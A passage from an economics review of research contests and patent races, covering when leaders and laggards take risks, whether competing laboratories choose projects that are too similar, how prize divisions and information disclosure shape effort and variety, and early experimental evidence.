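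This is why a leader that takes risks is not necessarily giving up its advantage. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) allow any degree of correlation between two contestants' risky options and find that both the correlation and the size of the lead are crucial to who takes risks. In a 2003 model of two investment funds, the leading fund takes more systematic risk (exposure to market-wide movements) than the trailing fund. Cabral's reasoning suggests an explanation. If the market gamble has a higher average return than the safe option, it corresponds to path A, and the leader should choose it more often.

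### More than one rival

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) models a winner-take-all contest with two periods. All players have the same ability and can add independent risk at no cost, up to a limit. With two players, the leader after the first period always takes no risk, and the follower always takes as much as it can. With three or more, the followers still take as much risk as they can, but the leader avoids risk only if its lead is large enough, because it has to beat whichever rival is luckiest.

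Suppose every rival takes the maximum risk allowed, a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the leader's chances against one rival and against two rivals who are tied with each other.

| Lead | One rival: safe / risky | Two rivals: safe / risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% / 58% | 38% / 42% |
| 1 | 84% / 76% | 71% / 63% |

A leader that stands still will probably win if it is 0.3 ahead of one rival, but will probably lose if it is 0.3 ahead of two. Each rival alone is unlikely to gain more than 0.3, but at least one of the two is likely to. With two rivals, the lead has to exceed about 0.52 before standing still is the better choice, and the required lead grows with the number of rivals.

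Chen and colleagues also find that with three or more players, everyone takes as much risk as possible in the first period. Whoever comes out ahead can then decide whether to protect the lead, and that option makes an early lead more valuable. With two players, first-period risk makes no difference, as in a single-round contest between equals.

In research, this means that the second-placed laboratory in a large field should not always behave as it would if the leader were its only rival, and that a laboratory with a narrow lead may have good reason to keep taking risks. But Chen and colleagues assume that each player's luck is independent. A laboratory that could copy some rivals' paths but not others would have to weigh the risk of an upset from each rival, and their model does not cover that choice.

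### Gambling or giving up

All these laggards stay in the race, but research costs money, and a laggard with poor prospects may do better to stop. Fudenberg and colleagues study two firms whose chance of discovery grows with experience. Each firm can build experience only at a fixed pace, so the one that starts first always has more. If both firms would lose money by racing all the way to a discovery, the later one drops out immediately, even if it started only a moment after the leader and would have had almost as good a chance of winning.

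The follower has no reason to start, because both competitors can foresee how the race would go. The leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying in worthwhile, and at that point the follower would still expect a loss and would have to leave. A small lead is no longer decisive when the follower can jump ahead. In a race with two stages, for example, a follower that makes the preliminary invention first becomes the favourite, and the original leader may then drop out. Fudenberg and colleagues find that a delay in seeing a rival's progress also allows overtaking.

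A risky move offers another way to jump ahead. In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), two firms can progress steadily or make a risky move that changes their progress at random, and either can leave at any time. Only the firm currently in front can win the prize, so a laggard gains nothing by staying unless it can overtake. While it stays, it takes the risky move, however poor the average return, but it quits once it is too far behind.

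Suppose the prize is £100 million, research costs each firm £5 million a year, the leader succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The risky move is as fast as steady work on average, but its progress over a year has a standard deviation equal to one year of steady work. In Liu's model, the laggard then keeps making the risky move until it is 1.9 years of work behind, when it quits. If the prize doubles, it quits at 2.7 years behind. If the risky move becomes half as variable, it quits at 0.9 years. As the variability approaches zero, so does the gap at which the laggard quits, which reproduces the result of Fudenberg and colleagues.

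The leader's choice depends on how much faster the risky move is on average. If it is no faster, the leader always works steadily. If it is at least 24 per cent faster in this example, the leader takes it however large its lead. Between these levels, the leader works steadily while the race is close but gambles when the laggard is almost ready to quit, because a lucky step would drive the laggard out and an unlucky one would still leave the leader well in front. Anderson and Cabral predict the opposite, that a leader plays safe when it is far ahead. Firms in their model cannot quit or change their average speed of progress, so a leader cannot gamble to drive out its rival or to progress faster on average.

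A laggard may also switch paths because the ordinary one has become too expensive. *Two Ways to the Top* models two firms on a quality ladder that can choose between a standard technology and a "crazy" one. The standard technology is more likely to succeed, but its cost to the follower rises with the gap between the firms. The crazy one costs the same at any distance. Once the gap is wide enough, the follower switches to the crazy technology, and a single success puts it ahead of the leader. The follower in this model would switch even if the correlation between the paths didn't matter, so an observer can't tell which of these motives a laggard has just from seeing it try something unusual.

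## Whether competition produces the right mix of projects

People who need a better battery do not care which laboratory builds it, but each laboratory wants to be the one that does. Dasgupta and Maskin quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who thought that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, Linus Pauling would almost certainly have found it soon afterwards. Watson and Crick would then have lost the credit, with very little loss to science.

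This difference affects the choice of research path. Suppose a new battery is worth £100 million to society and the prize is also £100 million. Two laboratories are both on path A, which works half the time, and they succeed or fail together. If one moves to an independent path B with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 50 to 60 per cent, which is worth £10 million to society. But the mover's expected prize falls from £25 million to £15 million, while its rival's rises from £25 million to £45 million, so the laboratory will stay on A. It would gain from moving only if B's chance of success were more than one third, whereas society would gain at any chance above zero, as long as B costs no more than A.

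### Paying the winner the full value

Competition can also be inefficient because innovators rarely capture the full value of their inventions, too many firms may enter a race, and managers may dislike risk more than society does. Dasgupta and Maskin exclude these problems by assumption. In their main model, two risk-neutral firms each choose a project. Society benefits only from the better result, and the firm that produced it receives that result's full social value, while the other firm gets nothing.

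The two firms' expected prizes then add up to the expected benefit to society. When a firm changes its project, the effect on society is the change in its own expected prize plus the change in its rival's, minus any extra cost. Because the firm ignores its rival's prize, it does too little of anything that would raise that prize and too much of anything that would lower it.

Moving away from a rival's project raises the rival's expected prize, because the rival is then more likely to succeed when the mover fails. The mover doesn't receive this benefit, so the firms choose projects that are too similar. In the earlier example with projects arranged along a line, the firms settled 0.38 apart, which gives a 47.6 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A planner would put them 0.85 apart. Each firm's own chance of success would fall from 38.5 to 33 per cent, but the correlation between their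 outcomes would fall from 0.62 to 0.15, and the chance of at least one success would rise to 51.5 per cent. Each firm's expected prize would rise from about 24 to 26 per cent of the full prize. Neither firm will move that far alone, because much of the benefit would go to the other.

Dasgupta and Maskin wanted to explain what the sociologist Robert Merton called "multiples", discoveries that several people make independently. They point out that multiples do not prove that research is too similar, because when nobody knows which attempt will work, several parallel attempts can be worthwhile, and some will succeed together. They tentatively conclude that there are more multiples than an efficient choice of projects would produce, and say of academics that "they work on projects which are far too similar".

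Firms also spend too much on improving their results. Suppose firm 1 and firm 2 each have a project whose result is equally likely to be worth any amount between £4 million and £5 million, and the two results are independent. The table shows what happens if firm 1 switches to another project while firm 2 keeps its original one.

| Range of firm 1's results | Firm 1's expected prize | Firm 2's expected prize | Expected benefit to society |
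|---|---|---|---|
| £4m to £5m | £2.33m | £2.33m | £4.67m |
| £4.5m to £5.5m | £4.42m | £0.60m | £5.02m |
| £3m to £6m | £2.61m | £2.28m | £4.89m |

Adding £0.5 million to every possible result is worth £2.08 million to firm 1 but only £0.35 million to society. Most of firm 1's gain is money that firm 2 would otherwise have won. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that competing firms choose projects with better expected results and higher costs than would be efficient. Similarly, firms overspend in the races modelled by Loury and by Lee and Wilde, and Whitmeyer finds that breakthroughs come inefficiently fast.

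### Too much risk, or too little

The last row of the table is Dasgupta and Maskin's own example of risk. The range from 3 to 6 is wider than the range from 4 to 5 but has the same average. Switching to the wider-range project raises firm 1's expected prize by £0.28 million but society's benefit by only £0.22 million. If that project cost £0.25 million more, firm 1 would still choose it, and society would be worse off.

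Firm 2 still wins half the time, but its prizes are worth less on average because it has exchanged some chances of a £5 million prize for equal chances of a £4 million one. Before, it always won with a result of £5 million and always lost with a result of £4 million. Now it loses a third of the time with the £5 million result and wins a third of the time with the £4 million result.

This finding depends on good results being common enough. Dasgupta and Maskin's condition is that a result's value multiplied by its probability density must rise with its value. A result twice as good must therefore be more than half as likely. A uniform distribution satisfies this condition, but a distribution with no upper limit cannot satisfy it over its whole range.

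When outstanding results are rare, firms may take too little risk. Suppose firm 2's result is always worth at least £1 million, averages £2 million, and exceeds £*x* million with probability 1/*x*², so it exceeds £2 million a quarter of the time and £3 million a ninth of the time. Firm 1 can have £2 million for certain or an even gamble between £1 million and £3 million. The gamble lowers firm 1's expected prize from £1.50 million to £1.33 million and raises firm 2's from £1 million to £1.33 million. Society would gain £0.17 million from the gamble, but firm 1 will choose the certain £2 million. Since the value of research is probably heavy-tailed, the finding that firms take too much risk seems less secure than the finding that they choose projects that are too similar.

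Whether competing firms take more risk than is socially optimal also depends on how discovery dates are distributed. Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, study a winner-take-all patent race and find that if invention times are symmetrically distributed, the market is never safer than the social optimum and may be riskier. This contradicted an earlier analysis by Dasgupta and Stiglitz. In Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's model, the gap between private and social risk depends on how skewed the discovery dates are and how risk-averse the competitors are.

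### When similarity is not a problem

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee find no bias towards similar projects, because nobody in their model cares about correlation between projects in itself. Dasgupta and Maskin do find such a bias, because firms in their model must give something up to choose projects that differ from their rivals'.

Suppose paths A and B each work half the time, independently, and the prize is again £100 million. If one of two laboratories moves from A to B, society's expected benefit rises from £50 million to £75 million, and the mover's expected prize rises from £25 million to £37.5 million. The laboratory's interests therefore conflict with society's only if B costs between £12.5 million and £25 million more than A, when the laboratory will stay on A even though a planner would want it to move. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, if unusual projects cost nothing extra and were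 just as promising, the firms would choose projects as far apart as possible, and so would a planner.

The bias also depends on how much the winner receives. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the values of the two results, then

better result = *x*₂ + (firm 1's lead over firm 2, or zero if it is behind)

Firm 1 cannot change *x*₂, so its project affects society only through its lead over firm 2. If the winner received only this lead, each firm would have the right incentive. A winner that receives the full value of its project is also paid for the value its rival would have produced anyway.

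Price competition can have a similar effect. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002) discusses a result by Sah and Stiglitz about firms that make the same product and try to cut its cost. If two firms succeed, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit, so a project pays only if no other firm succeeds. Suppose a lone success earns £100 million, and each project costs £10 million and has an independent 30 per cent chance of success. A fourth project adds £10.3 million to expected earnings and a fifth would add only £7.2 million, so the industry runs four projects, whether one firm runs them all or four firms run one each. If a lone success is also worth £100 million to society, a planner would choose four as well.

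In the battery example, two laboratories on path A would always tie. If ties pay nothing, either laboratory would move to path B, even if B had only a tiny chance of success. But Farrell and colleagues show that the Sah and Stiglitz result fails under softer competition, where several successful firms can all profit.

### Consumers, mergers and patents

Duplicated success can benefit consumers, because two firms with the same new technology may compete on price. Letina counts this benefit. Suppose, as before, that a hundred approaches are equally likely to be the right one. A single successful firm earns £100 million, but the innovation is worth £150 million to society, because consumers also gain. If two firms succeed, each earns £20 million, and lower prices raise the social value to £180 million.

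As before, firms pursue an approach that no other firm is trying if it costs less than £1 million, and duplicate one that costs less than £200,000. Society would benefit from new approaches that cost up to £1.5 million and duplicates that cost up to £300,000, so the market has too little variety and too little duplication. If competition were so weak that two successful firms earned £50 million each and prices did not fall, firms would duplicate approaches that cost up to £500,000, and all of that duplication would be wasted.

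Letina finds that firms can duplicate each other's research too much, too little or the right amount. But in a large class of models where all firms sell the same product, they explore too few approaches to cutting production costs. Mergers either reduce this variety further or leave it unchanged, unless they also make the firms more efficient. This partly supports the US Department of Justice's reasoning when it blocked the merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 1998. The merger would have reduced the number of suppliers of military aircraft and electronic systems from three to two, and officials worried mainly about losing different approaches to innovation, not about the amount of research funding.

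Patents can cause the opposite problem, too much variety. Farrell and colleagues consider two paths to the same cost saving. A patent on one path stops rivals from using that path but not the other. Suppose a firm is certain to succeed on path A, and its rival has a 40 per cent chance on path B. The firm would earn £100 million as a monopolist but only £30 million if the rival also succeeded. Patenting B first would therefore be worth £28 million to the firm, because it removes a 40 per cent chance of losing £70 million. A second success brings society no further cost saving, but the firm may still research both paths, even when concentrating on one would be more efficient.

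This incentive to spread out depends on the paths being substitutes. In *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects*, Choi studies components that must be combined to make a final product. A firm that patents one component can hold up a rival that has developed another. Each firm therefore hurries to claim a component, and too many firms work on the easier one.

### Crowding on the best problems

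Competition also affects which problems researchers try to solve. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers who choose among problems of different value. Fixing the number rules out the excess research that can occur in a patent race with free entry. The private reward for a solution equals its social value, so any misallocation of researchers across problems comes from competition itself.

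Suppose one problem is worth £80 million and another £40 million. A researcher working alone on either one has a 37.5 per cent chance of solving it, and two working on the same one have a combined chance of 50 per cent. If both choose the £80 million problem, each expects £20 million. If one moved to the other problem, the researcher who stayed would expect £30 million and the one who moved £15 million, raising the total from £40 million to £45 million. Neither will move, because the one who did would expect £5 million less.

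In the full model, the most attractive areas get too many researchers and the least attractive too few. This holds when the chance of discovery responds less and less to extra researchers as an area fills up, as it does in the standard patent-race model. An easy problem of modest value can offer the best return per researcher, so the most attractive, or "hot", areas are not necessarily the most important. In one of Hopenhayn and Squintani's rough calculations, the best allocation is worth up to about 20 per cent more than the competitive one.

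The loss can be much larger if researchers move on to new problems. Suppose the two problems are worth £90 million and £30 million, and the researchers have two years. A planner with only one year would be indifferent between putting both researchers on the £90 million problem and splitting them. With two years, the planner would split them in the first year, because both could work on the better problem in the second if it remained unsolved. This raises the expected total from £75 million to £76.6 million. The researchers would still both start on the better problem, since either one would lose about £10 million by leaving it to the other. Because nobody owns an unsolved problem, neither researcher has a reason to save it for later. Patents don't fix this because they reward people only once a problem is solved.

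Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, also find that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects. In their model, firms may make the opposite mistake of working on difficult inventions because they can keep more of the value.

### Rewarding only the first discoverer

Philosophers of science have used similar models to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argues that the desire for a prize can spread scientists across research programmes better than a pure desire for truth. His examples include continental drift, which seemed physically impossible in the 1920s and 1930s. Most geologists had good reason to reject it, but geology benefited because Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on it.

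In Kitcher's main model, *N* scientists want to find the structure of an important molecule, and they can use method I or method II. At most one method will work. If *n* scientists use a method, then

chance that the method succeeds = *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the highest chance the method can reach and *k* measures how quickly extra scientists help. Suppose there are 100 scientists, *p* is 0.6 for method I and 0.3 for method II, and *k* is 0.1. Scientists who simply choose the better method will all choose method I, and the structure will be found 60 per cent of the time.

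Now suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being the discoverer. With all 100 on method I, each has a 0.6 per cent chance of the prize. The first to switch to method II would have a chance of almost 2.9 per cent. Others follow until 68 are on method I and 32 on method II, at which point no one can gain by switching. The chance of finding the structure is then 88.7 per cent.

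The best division is 53 and 47, which would give an 89.4 per cent chance of success. Prize-seekers spread out far more than scientists who ignore each other's choices, but still not enough. The sixty-eighth scientist on method I adds 0.007 percentage points to the chance of success but would add 0.12 points on method II. The scientist stays because the prize depends on the average success per person on a method, not on what one more person adds.

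Kitcher's argument can hold together with Dasgupta and Maskin's because Kitcher compares prize-seekers with scientists who all choose the most promising method, while Dasgupta and Maskin compare competing firms with an ideal planner. In both models, someone who leaves a crowded path benefits those who stay but isn't rewarded for doing so. In the example, prize-seekers fall only slightly short of the best division because a method needs few scientists to get close to its highest chance of success. If *k* is 0.03 instead of 0.1, methods need more scientists, and prize-seekers divide 80 to 20 and succeed 68 per cent of the time. The best division, 62 to 38, would succeed 71 per cent of the time, and putting everyone on method I would succeed 57 per cent of the time.

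Prize-seekers may also fail to spread out at all if a method needs a critical mass. In another of Kitcher's models, a method's chance of success rises slowly as the first scientists join, then quickly, until it reaches a maximum. In an example where reaching that maximum takes 30 scientists and everyone starts on method I, a scientist who switched alone would have a 0.1 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 0.6 per cent for staying. But if a laboratory director moved ten people together, each would have almost a 0.8 per cent chance. Others would then follow until both methods had as many scientists as they could use. Kitcher concludes that a certain amount of local autocracy can make science more flexible.

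Michael Strevens applies this kind of reasoning to the priority rule, under which the first discoverer gets the credit and everyone else gets almost none. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) explains the rule as a way to allocate resources among research programmes for the greatest benefit to society. *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) still holds that the rule brings scientists close to the best distribution, but describes several ways one programme can attract far more researchers than it should. If scientists are biased towards a programme, crowding makes that programme less attractive, which limits the herding but does not eliminate it.

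Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, describe this defence of the priority rule as concerning how scientists divide themselves among existing programmes. Starting a new programme raises a further problem, which Mandler (2011), in *Maximizing the value of science*, studies in a model with no race and no duplication. In this model, each scientist chooses the project with the highest expected value but ignores the later projects it might make possible for others.

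Suppose three scientists choose projects in turn, and an established field offers each a project worth 1. The first project in a new field is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, measured relative to the average new field, and later projects there are worth the same as the first. The first scientist chooses the established field because a certain 1 is better than an average of 0. The other two then face the same choice and do the same, for a total of 3. If the first scientist had tried the new field, the other two could have followed after a success or chosen the established field after a failure. The first scientist would have expected 0 and the others 5.5 each, for a total of 11.

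Rewarding citations might help, because the founder of a field gets credit for the work that follows, but Mandler finds that it does not always help and can lead scientists to start too many new fields. Poor communication can also help, since scientists who do not know what others are doing may have to try something new. For example, by the late 1960s many particle physicists had abandoned quantum field theory for the fashionable "bootstrap model". A relatively isolated group in the Soviet Union kept working on gauge fields, which later became part of the standard model.

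## How prizes and information change effort, risk and variety

A sponsor who runs a research contest can set its rules, whereas nobody sets the rules of the competition for scientific priority. The sponsor can divide the prize money differently among the ranks, pay for something other than rank, or tell participants more about the research paths and about each other.

### How many laboratories should win

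Suppose ten laboratories compete for a total prize budget of 1, an effort of *e* costs *e*²/2, and no laboratory can influence its own luck. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) finds that, when participants are risk-neutral, the division of the budget that produces the most effort always gives equal prizes to some number of top ranks and nothing to the rest. The table gives each laboratory's effort for three such divisions, under the same kinds of noise as in the earlier comparison of field sizes.

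| Number of equal prizes | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

More winners mean smaller prizes, so adding winners raises effort only if near-ties are much more common further down the ranking. With normal noise, a little extra effort is as likely to lift a laboratory out of last place as into first, so splitting the budget into nine equal prizes, one for every laboratory but the last, cuts effort to a ninth. With heavy-tailed noise, the best result is usually far ahead of the next, while the worst results lie close together. Extra effort is then 45 times as likely to lift a laboratory out of last place as into first, so effort rises even though each prize is a ninth the size.

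Drugov and Ryvkin prove that a single prize is best when the failure rate of the noise rises, and that prizes for everyone but the last are best when it falls. If the failure rate rises and then falls, a large enough contest should have several winners, and the best number of winners grows with the number of participants. If the noise is symmetric, fewer than half of the participants should win.

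Sharing the prize can also reverse the effect of entry on total effort. With heavy-tailed noise, as the field grows from two laboratories to ten, total effort falls from 0.67 to 0.18 if there is a single prize, but rises from 0.67 to 0.91 if all but the last laboratory receive equal prizes.

However, a sponsor who wants one excellent battery may gain little from sharing the prize, unless the noise is only measurement error. In this example, luck adds a median of 13.9 to the result of the luckiest of ten laboratories, while sharing the prize adds only about 0.07 to the winning result.

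### When participants choose their own risk

The entrants in the Rainhill Trials, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway's 1829 contest, chose how much risk to take. *Cycloped* was powered by a horse and was fairly predictable. *Novelty*, the first tank locomotive, could have been more powerful than any earlier locomotive, but it could also have failed badly. The winner was *Rocket*, a steam locomotive that combined several recent innovations.

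Kim and colleagues use this example to motivate their model. In it, participants can add any fair gamble to their effort, and no division of the budget produces more expected effort than a single prize. The size of the single prize's advantage depends on how the cost of effort rises. For ten laboratories with a cost of *e*²/2, their formulas give the following average efforts.

| | One prize | Nine equal prizes |
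|---|---|---|
| Effort alone decides the ranking | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Laboratories can add any fair gamble | 0.32 | 0.32 |

When effort alone decides the ranking, each laboratory varies its effort at random so that rivals cannot narrowly outdo it. A single prize makes this variation extreme, with many laboratories doing very little and a few doing a lot. Because each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before, such extremes lower average effort. Sharing the prize narrows the range of effort and raises the average.

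Gambling lets a laboratory keep its effort steady and still have an unpredictable result, at a lower cost than varying its effort. In equilibrium, the expected prize rises in proportion to performance over the relevant range. The average prize is 0.1, so one more unit of performance raises the expected prize by 0.1 divided by average performance, however the sponsor divides the budget. Setting this equal to the marginal cost gives an effort of 0.32 in either case, so the division of the prizes changes only the spread of results.

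Whitmeyer finds that more unequal prizes raise average performance as well as risk. The rank-order version of the model assumes that, among distributions of results with the same average, riskier ones cost less. For example, if the cost depends on the average square root of performance, an even chance of scoring 0 or 2 costs less than a certain score of 1. In this case, with three laboratories, replacing prizes of two thirds and one third with a single prize raises average performance by 35 per cent. The best result that anyone attempts becomes 2.25 times as good, but the median result falls by 44 per cent.

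The effect of unequal prizes on average output therefore depends largely on whether riskier research costs more or less. Unequal prizes push laboratories towards a wider spread of results. If a wider spread saves money, as Whitmeyer assumes, competition turns the saving into higher average output. If it costs nothing, as when Kim and colleagues combine free gambles with rising marginal costs, the average stays the same. If it costs money, the average falls. Kim and colleagues point out that risk could plausibly raise or lower costs, since developing creative designs can be expensive, but so can removing errors from a production process.

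Drugov and Ryvkin argue for sharing the prize on different grounds, because laboratories in their model cannot change the spread of outcomes. Their argument applies best where the heavy tail comes from nature or the market rather than from the choice of project.

### When the sponsor does not know the noise

A sponsor may not know whether luck has a heavy tail. In *Robust Tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2026) look for the prizes that produce the most effort in the worst case, when the sponsor knows only an upper limit on the noise's entropy, a measure of how widely the noise spreads. A contest with one big prize gap between winners and losers may produce little effort, because near-ties may be rare at the rank where the gap falls.

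In a very large contest, the best protection is to spend the same amount on every step of the ranking. A higher prize for reaching tenth place goes to all ten laboratories at that rank or above, while a higher prize for reaching first place goes to only one. Equal spending therefore makes the steps steeper towards the top. A laboratory that beats a fraction *z* of the field receives

prize = −log(1 − *z*) × average prize

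The median laboratory gets 69 per cent of the average prize, one at the 90th percentile gets 2.3 times the average, and the top tenth receive a third of the prize money.

In small contests, the robust schedule is close to winner-take-all, although every rank except the last receives something and first place has a prize of its own. The share of effort that a sponsor could lose by offering a single prize instead grows quickly with the number of participants. With quadratic effort costs, the loss could be up to 35.5 per cent with four participants and up to 98.9 per cent with ten. These figures assume the most damaging noise that the limit allows, so a sponsor with some experience of the field might reasonably accept a less cautious design. The schedule protects effort only against luck that participants do not choose.

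### Paying for the lead over a rival

The winner's prize doesn't depend on its margin of victory, however the budget is divided. In Whitmeyer's winner-take-all patent race, each firm's chance of having succeeded by any given date is therefore at least as high as a planner would want.

Suppose a breakthrough is worth £100 million, discounted continuously at 10 per cent a year. A firm that succeeds after four years, one year before its rival, wins £67 million in today's money. The rival's breakthrough a year later would have been worth £61 million in today's money, so society gains only about £6 million from having it earlier. The firm's incentive to hurry is therefore much larger than the benefit to society.

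Paying only for the lead over the rival would align the two, and the same principle can encourage variety. In *Inducing Variety*, Letina and Schmutzler study a buyer who cannot contract on research approaches or quality but can let suppliers choose from a list of prices after everyone has seen the results. Their preferred design, the bonus tournament, has only two prices.

Suppose research approaches lie along a line from 0 to 1, and the ideal one is equally likely to be anywhere on it. An innovation is worth £20 million minus £16 million times its distance from the ideal, and research costs each of two suppliers £2 million. If the better innovation wins a fixed prize, both suppliers choose the middle, because moving away from it would lower their chance of winning. The result is worth £16 million on average. If one supplier chose 0.25 and the other 0.75, the better result would be worth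 £18 million on average.

The buyer can produce this outcome by letting each supplier ask for either £8 million or nothing, then buying whichever innovation is worth more after subtracting the price. A supplier can therefore win at the high price only if its innovation is worth at least £8 million more than its rival's. With suppliers at 0.25 and 0.75, the first can do this when the ideal lies between 0 and 0.25, and the second when it lies between 0.75 and 1. Each earns the £8 million a quarter of the time, which just covers its research costs.

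If the supplier at 0.25 moved to 0.3, its lead could never exceed £7.2 million, so it could not earn the bonus. If it moved to 0.2, it could still earn the bonus, but only 22.5 per cent of the time. It therefore stays where it is. The suppliers could also settle at 0.2 and 0.7, since the bonus fixes only the distance between them, but the one at 0.2 would then expect to lose money.

The buyer pays £4 million on average, the same as the smallest fixed prize that would cover both suppliers' costs, and gets an innovation worth £2 million more. If suppliers could ask for any price, the winner would charge the full difference in value between its innovation and its rival's. The suppliers would still choose the same approaches, but the buyer would pay £6 million on average.

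The bonus tournament requires suppliers to see each other's quality before they name a price, as they can in public trials such as the US Air Force's 1974 contest between the YF-16 and YF-17 fighters. The tournament also works less well if suppliers can take part without doing any research, or if unusual approaches cost much more. Letina and Schmutzler show that no contest produces variety once such problems are severe enough.

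### Telling participants which path looks promising

A sponsor may have evidence about the research paths themselves. When Netflix ran a competition for recommendation algorithms, it released only part of its data on users' preferences. Participants can use such data to see which methods seem to work, but they may then put too little money into the alternatives.

In Lemus and Temnyalov's model, contestants divide their spending between paths in proportion to each path's chance of being right. Suppose path A has a 40 per cent chance and path B 60 per cent. The sponsor can publish a test that identifies the right path 75 per cent of the time. A result in favour of A raises A's chance to 67 per cent, and a result in favour of B lowers A's chance to 18 per cent.

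Suppose also that spending £*x* million on the right path produces a solution with probability 1 − e^(−0.08*x*). With five laboratories, the chance of a solution is as follows.

| Prize | Test kept secret | Test published |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| £100 million | 95.6% | 94.4% |

With the larger prize, the laboratories spend £80 million. Without the test, £32 million of this goes to path A, which is enough for a good chance of success if A is right. After a result in favour of B, A receives only about £15 million. The extra money for B adds little, because B already had plenty, but the cut to A greatly reduces the chance of success if the test is wrong. With the smaller prize, both paths are short of money, so concentrating it on the path favoured by the result is more valuable.

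Lemus and Temnyalov find that larger prizes and more competitors favour less disclosure under a condition on how quickly the returns to spending decline. A test that identified the right path for certain would always be worth publishing. They also show that information can replace some of the prize. In this example, where a solution is worth £100 million, the best disclosure policy lowers the best prize from £35.6 million to £32.1 million and raises the sponsor's expected net benefit from £33 million to £37 million.

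### Telling participants where they stand

Information about rivals can also substitute for prize money. In *Procuring New Ideas*, Bossard, Möller and Roux (2026) model two participants who have each developed one idea and can pay for a second. Each idea's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, and the best idea wins. Before deciding whether to pay, participants learn either only the value of their own idea, that value and who is ahead, or the values of both ideas.

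Suppose the prize is £100 million and a second idea costs £25 million. If participants know only their own result, each pays for a second idea when its first is in the bottom 40 per cent of possible ideas. If they also learn the ranking, the leader pays only if its idea is in the bottom 29 per cent, while the follower pays if its own is in the bottom 50 per cent. If both values are public, the follower bases its decision on the leader's idea instead, and gives up if that idea is in the top quarter.

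The table gives the average number of second ideas that the two participants develop between them.

| Cost of a second idea | Own result only | Ranking | Both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| £25 million | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| £45 million | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Secrecy produces the most ideas when the prize is large relative to the cost of an idea, and full information produces the most when the prize is relatively small. Seeing the full results discourages followers if the leader's idea is strong but encourages them if it is weak. When the prize is small relative to the cost, few followers would have tried without this information, so it encourages more of them than it discourages. For prizes in between, revealing only the ranking produces slightly more ideas than secrecy or full information.

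More ideas do not necessarily produce a better winner. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a second idea costs £25 million, the winning idea scores 76.1 on average under secrecy, 75.8 when participants know only the ranking and 75.9 when they know both results. Revealing only the ranking leads to the most ideas but the lowest average winning score, because it shifts spending from leaders with weak ideas to followers whose new idea will often still lose. Revealing both results gives almost the same quality with over a fifth fewer second ideas.

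Bossard and colleagues tested the model with 324 students. As predicted, larger prizes raised investment, but the increase was over a third smaller when students knew both results than when they knew only the ranking. At the smallest prize, students who knew both results were about 7 percentage points more likely to invest than those who knew only the ranking. The experiment did not support the prediction that revealing only the ranking works best at intermediate prizes. Students who knew both results invested more when the results were close, even though closeness does not affect whether an independent new idea will win. This rivalry may make revealing both results more useful to a sponsor than the model suggests.

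### What a safer contest gives up

A sponsor that wants fewer extreme failures can share the prize more widely, but it may lose extreme successes too. In Kim and colleagues' model with ten laboratories, replacing one prize with nine equal ones leaves average effort at 0.32 but lowers the expected value of the best result from 1.66 to 0.35.

Splitting the prize can also reduce variety. Suppose three laboratories compete for a guaranteed prize, two of them are on path A, and A has a 50 per cent chance of working. With a single prize, the third laboratory prefers an independent path B if B has more than a one-in-three chance of working. With two equal prizes, B needs more than a two-in-three chance. The third laboratory would then choose A even if B were somewhat more promising, because it is certain to miss a prize only if it chooses B and B fails while A works. Letina and Schmutzler similarly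 find that adding a second prize to a fixed-prize contest with more than three suppliers increases duplication.

Prizes set to maximize effort can also increase risk. Under Drugov and Ryvkin's rule for symmetric noise, fewer than half of the participants should win, which is exactly when riskier projects are favoured under the one-half rule. Laboratories that choose riskier projects may then also work less, as in Hvide's equilibrium of low effort and high risk.

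Reducing the whole prize budget avoids some of these trade-offs but does little to improve safety. In Kim and colleagues' model, when effort *e* has a cost of *e*²/2, halving every prize lowers effort by 29 per cent but does not change the spread of results relative to their average.

Variety also has a drawback. In the bonus tournament, moving the suppliers from the middle to 0.25 and 0.75 raises the average value of the better innovation from £16 million to £18 million, but lowers the average value of each supplier's own innovation to £15 million. If one supplier withdrew after choosing its approach, the buyer would be worse off than if both had stayed in the middle.

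## What experiments and field data show

Most tests of tournament models come from settings with repeated, similar contests and recorded results, such as economics laboratories, programming websites and scientific databases. Even there, researchers usually have to infer effort and risk-taking from a score, a design or a publication date.

### Effort and the number of rivals

Tournament theory predicts average effort fairly well. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, trace the laboratory work back to a 1987 experiment by Bull, Schotter and Weigelt, in which average effort generally followed the theory but individuals varied widely. Later experiments confirmed that rank-based pay cancels out shared luck, which was one of Lazear and Rosen's reasons for expecting such pay. The theory does worse in all-pay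 auctions, where in most experiments the participants together spend far more than the prize is worth.

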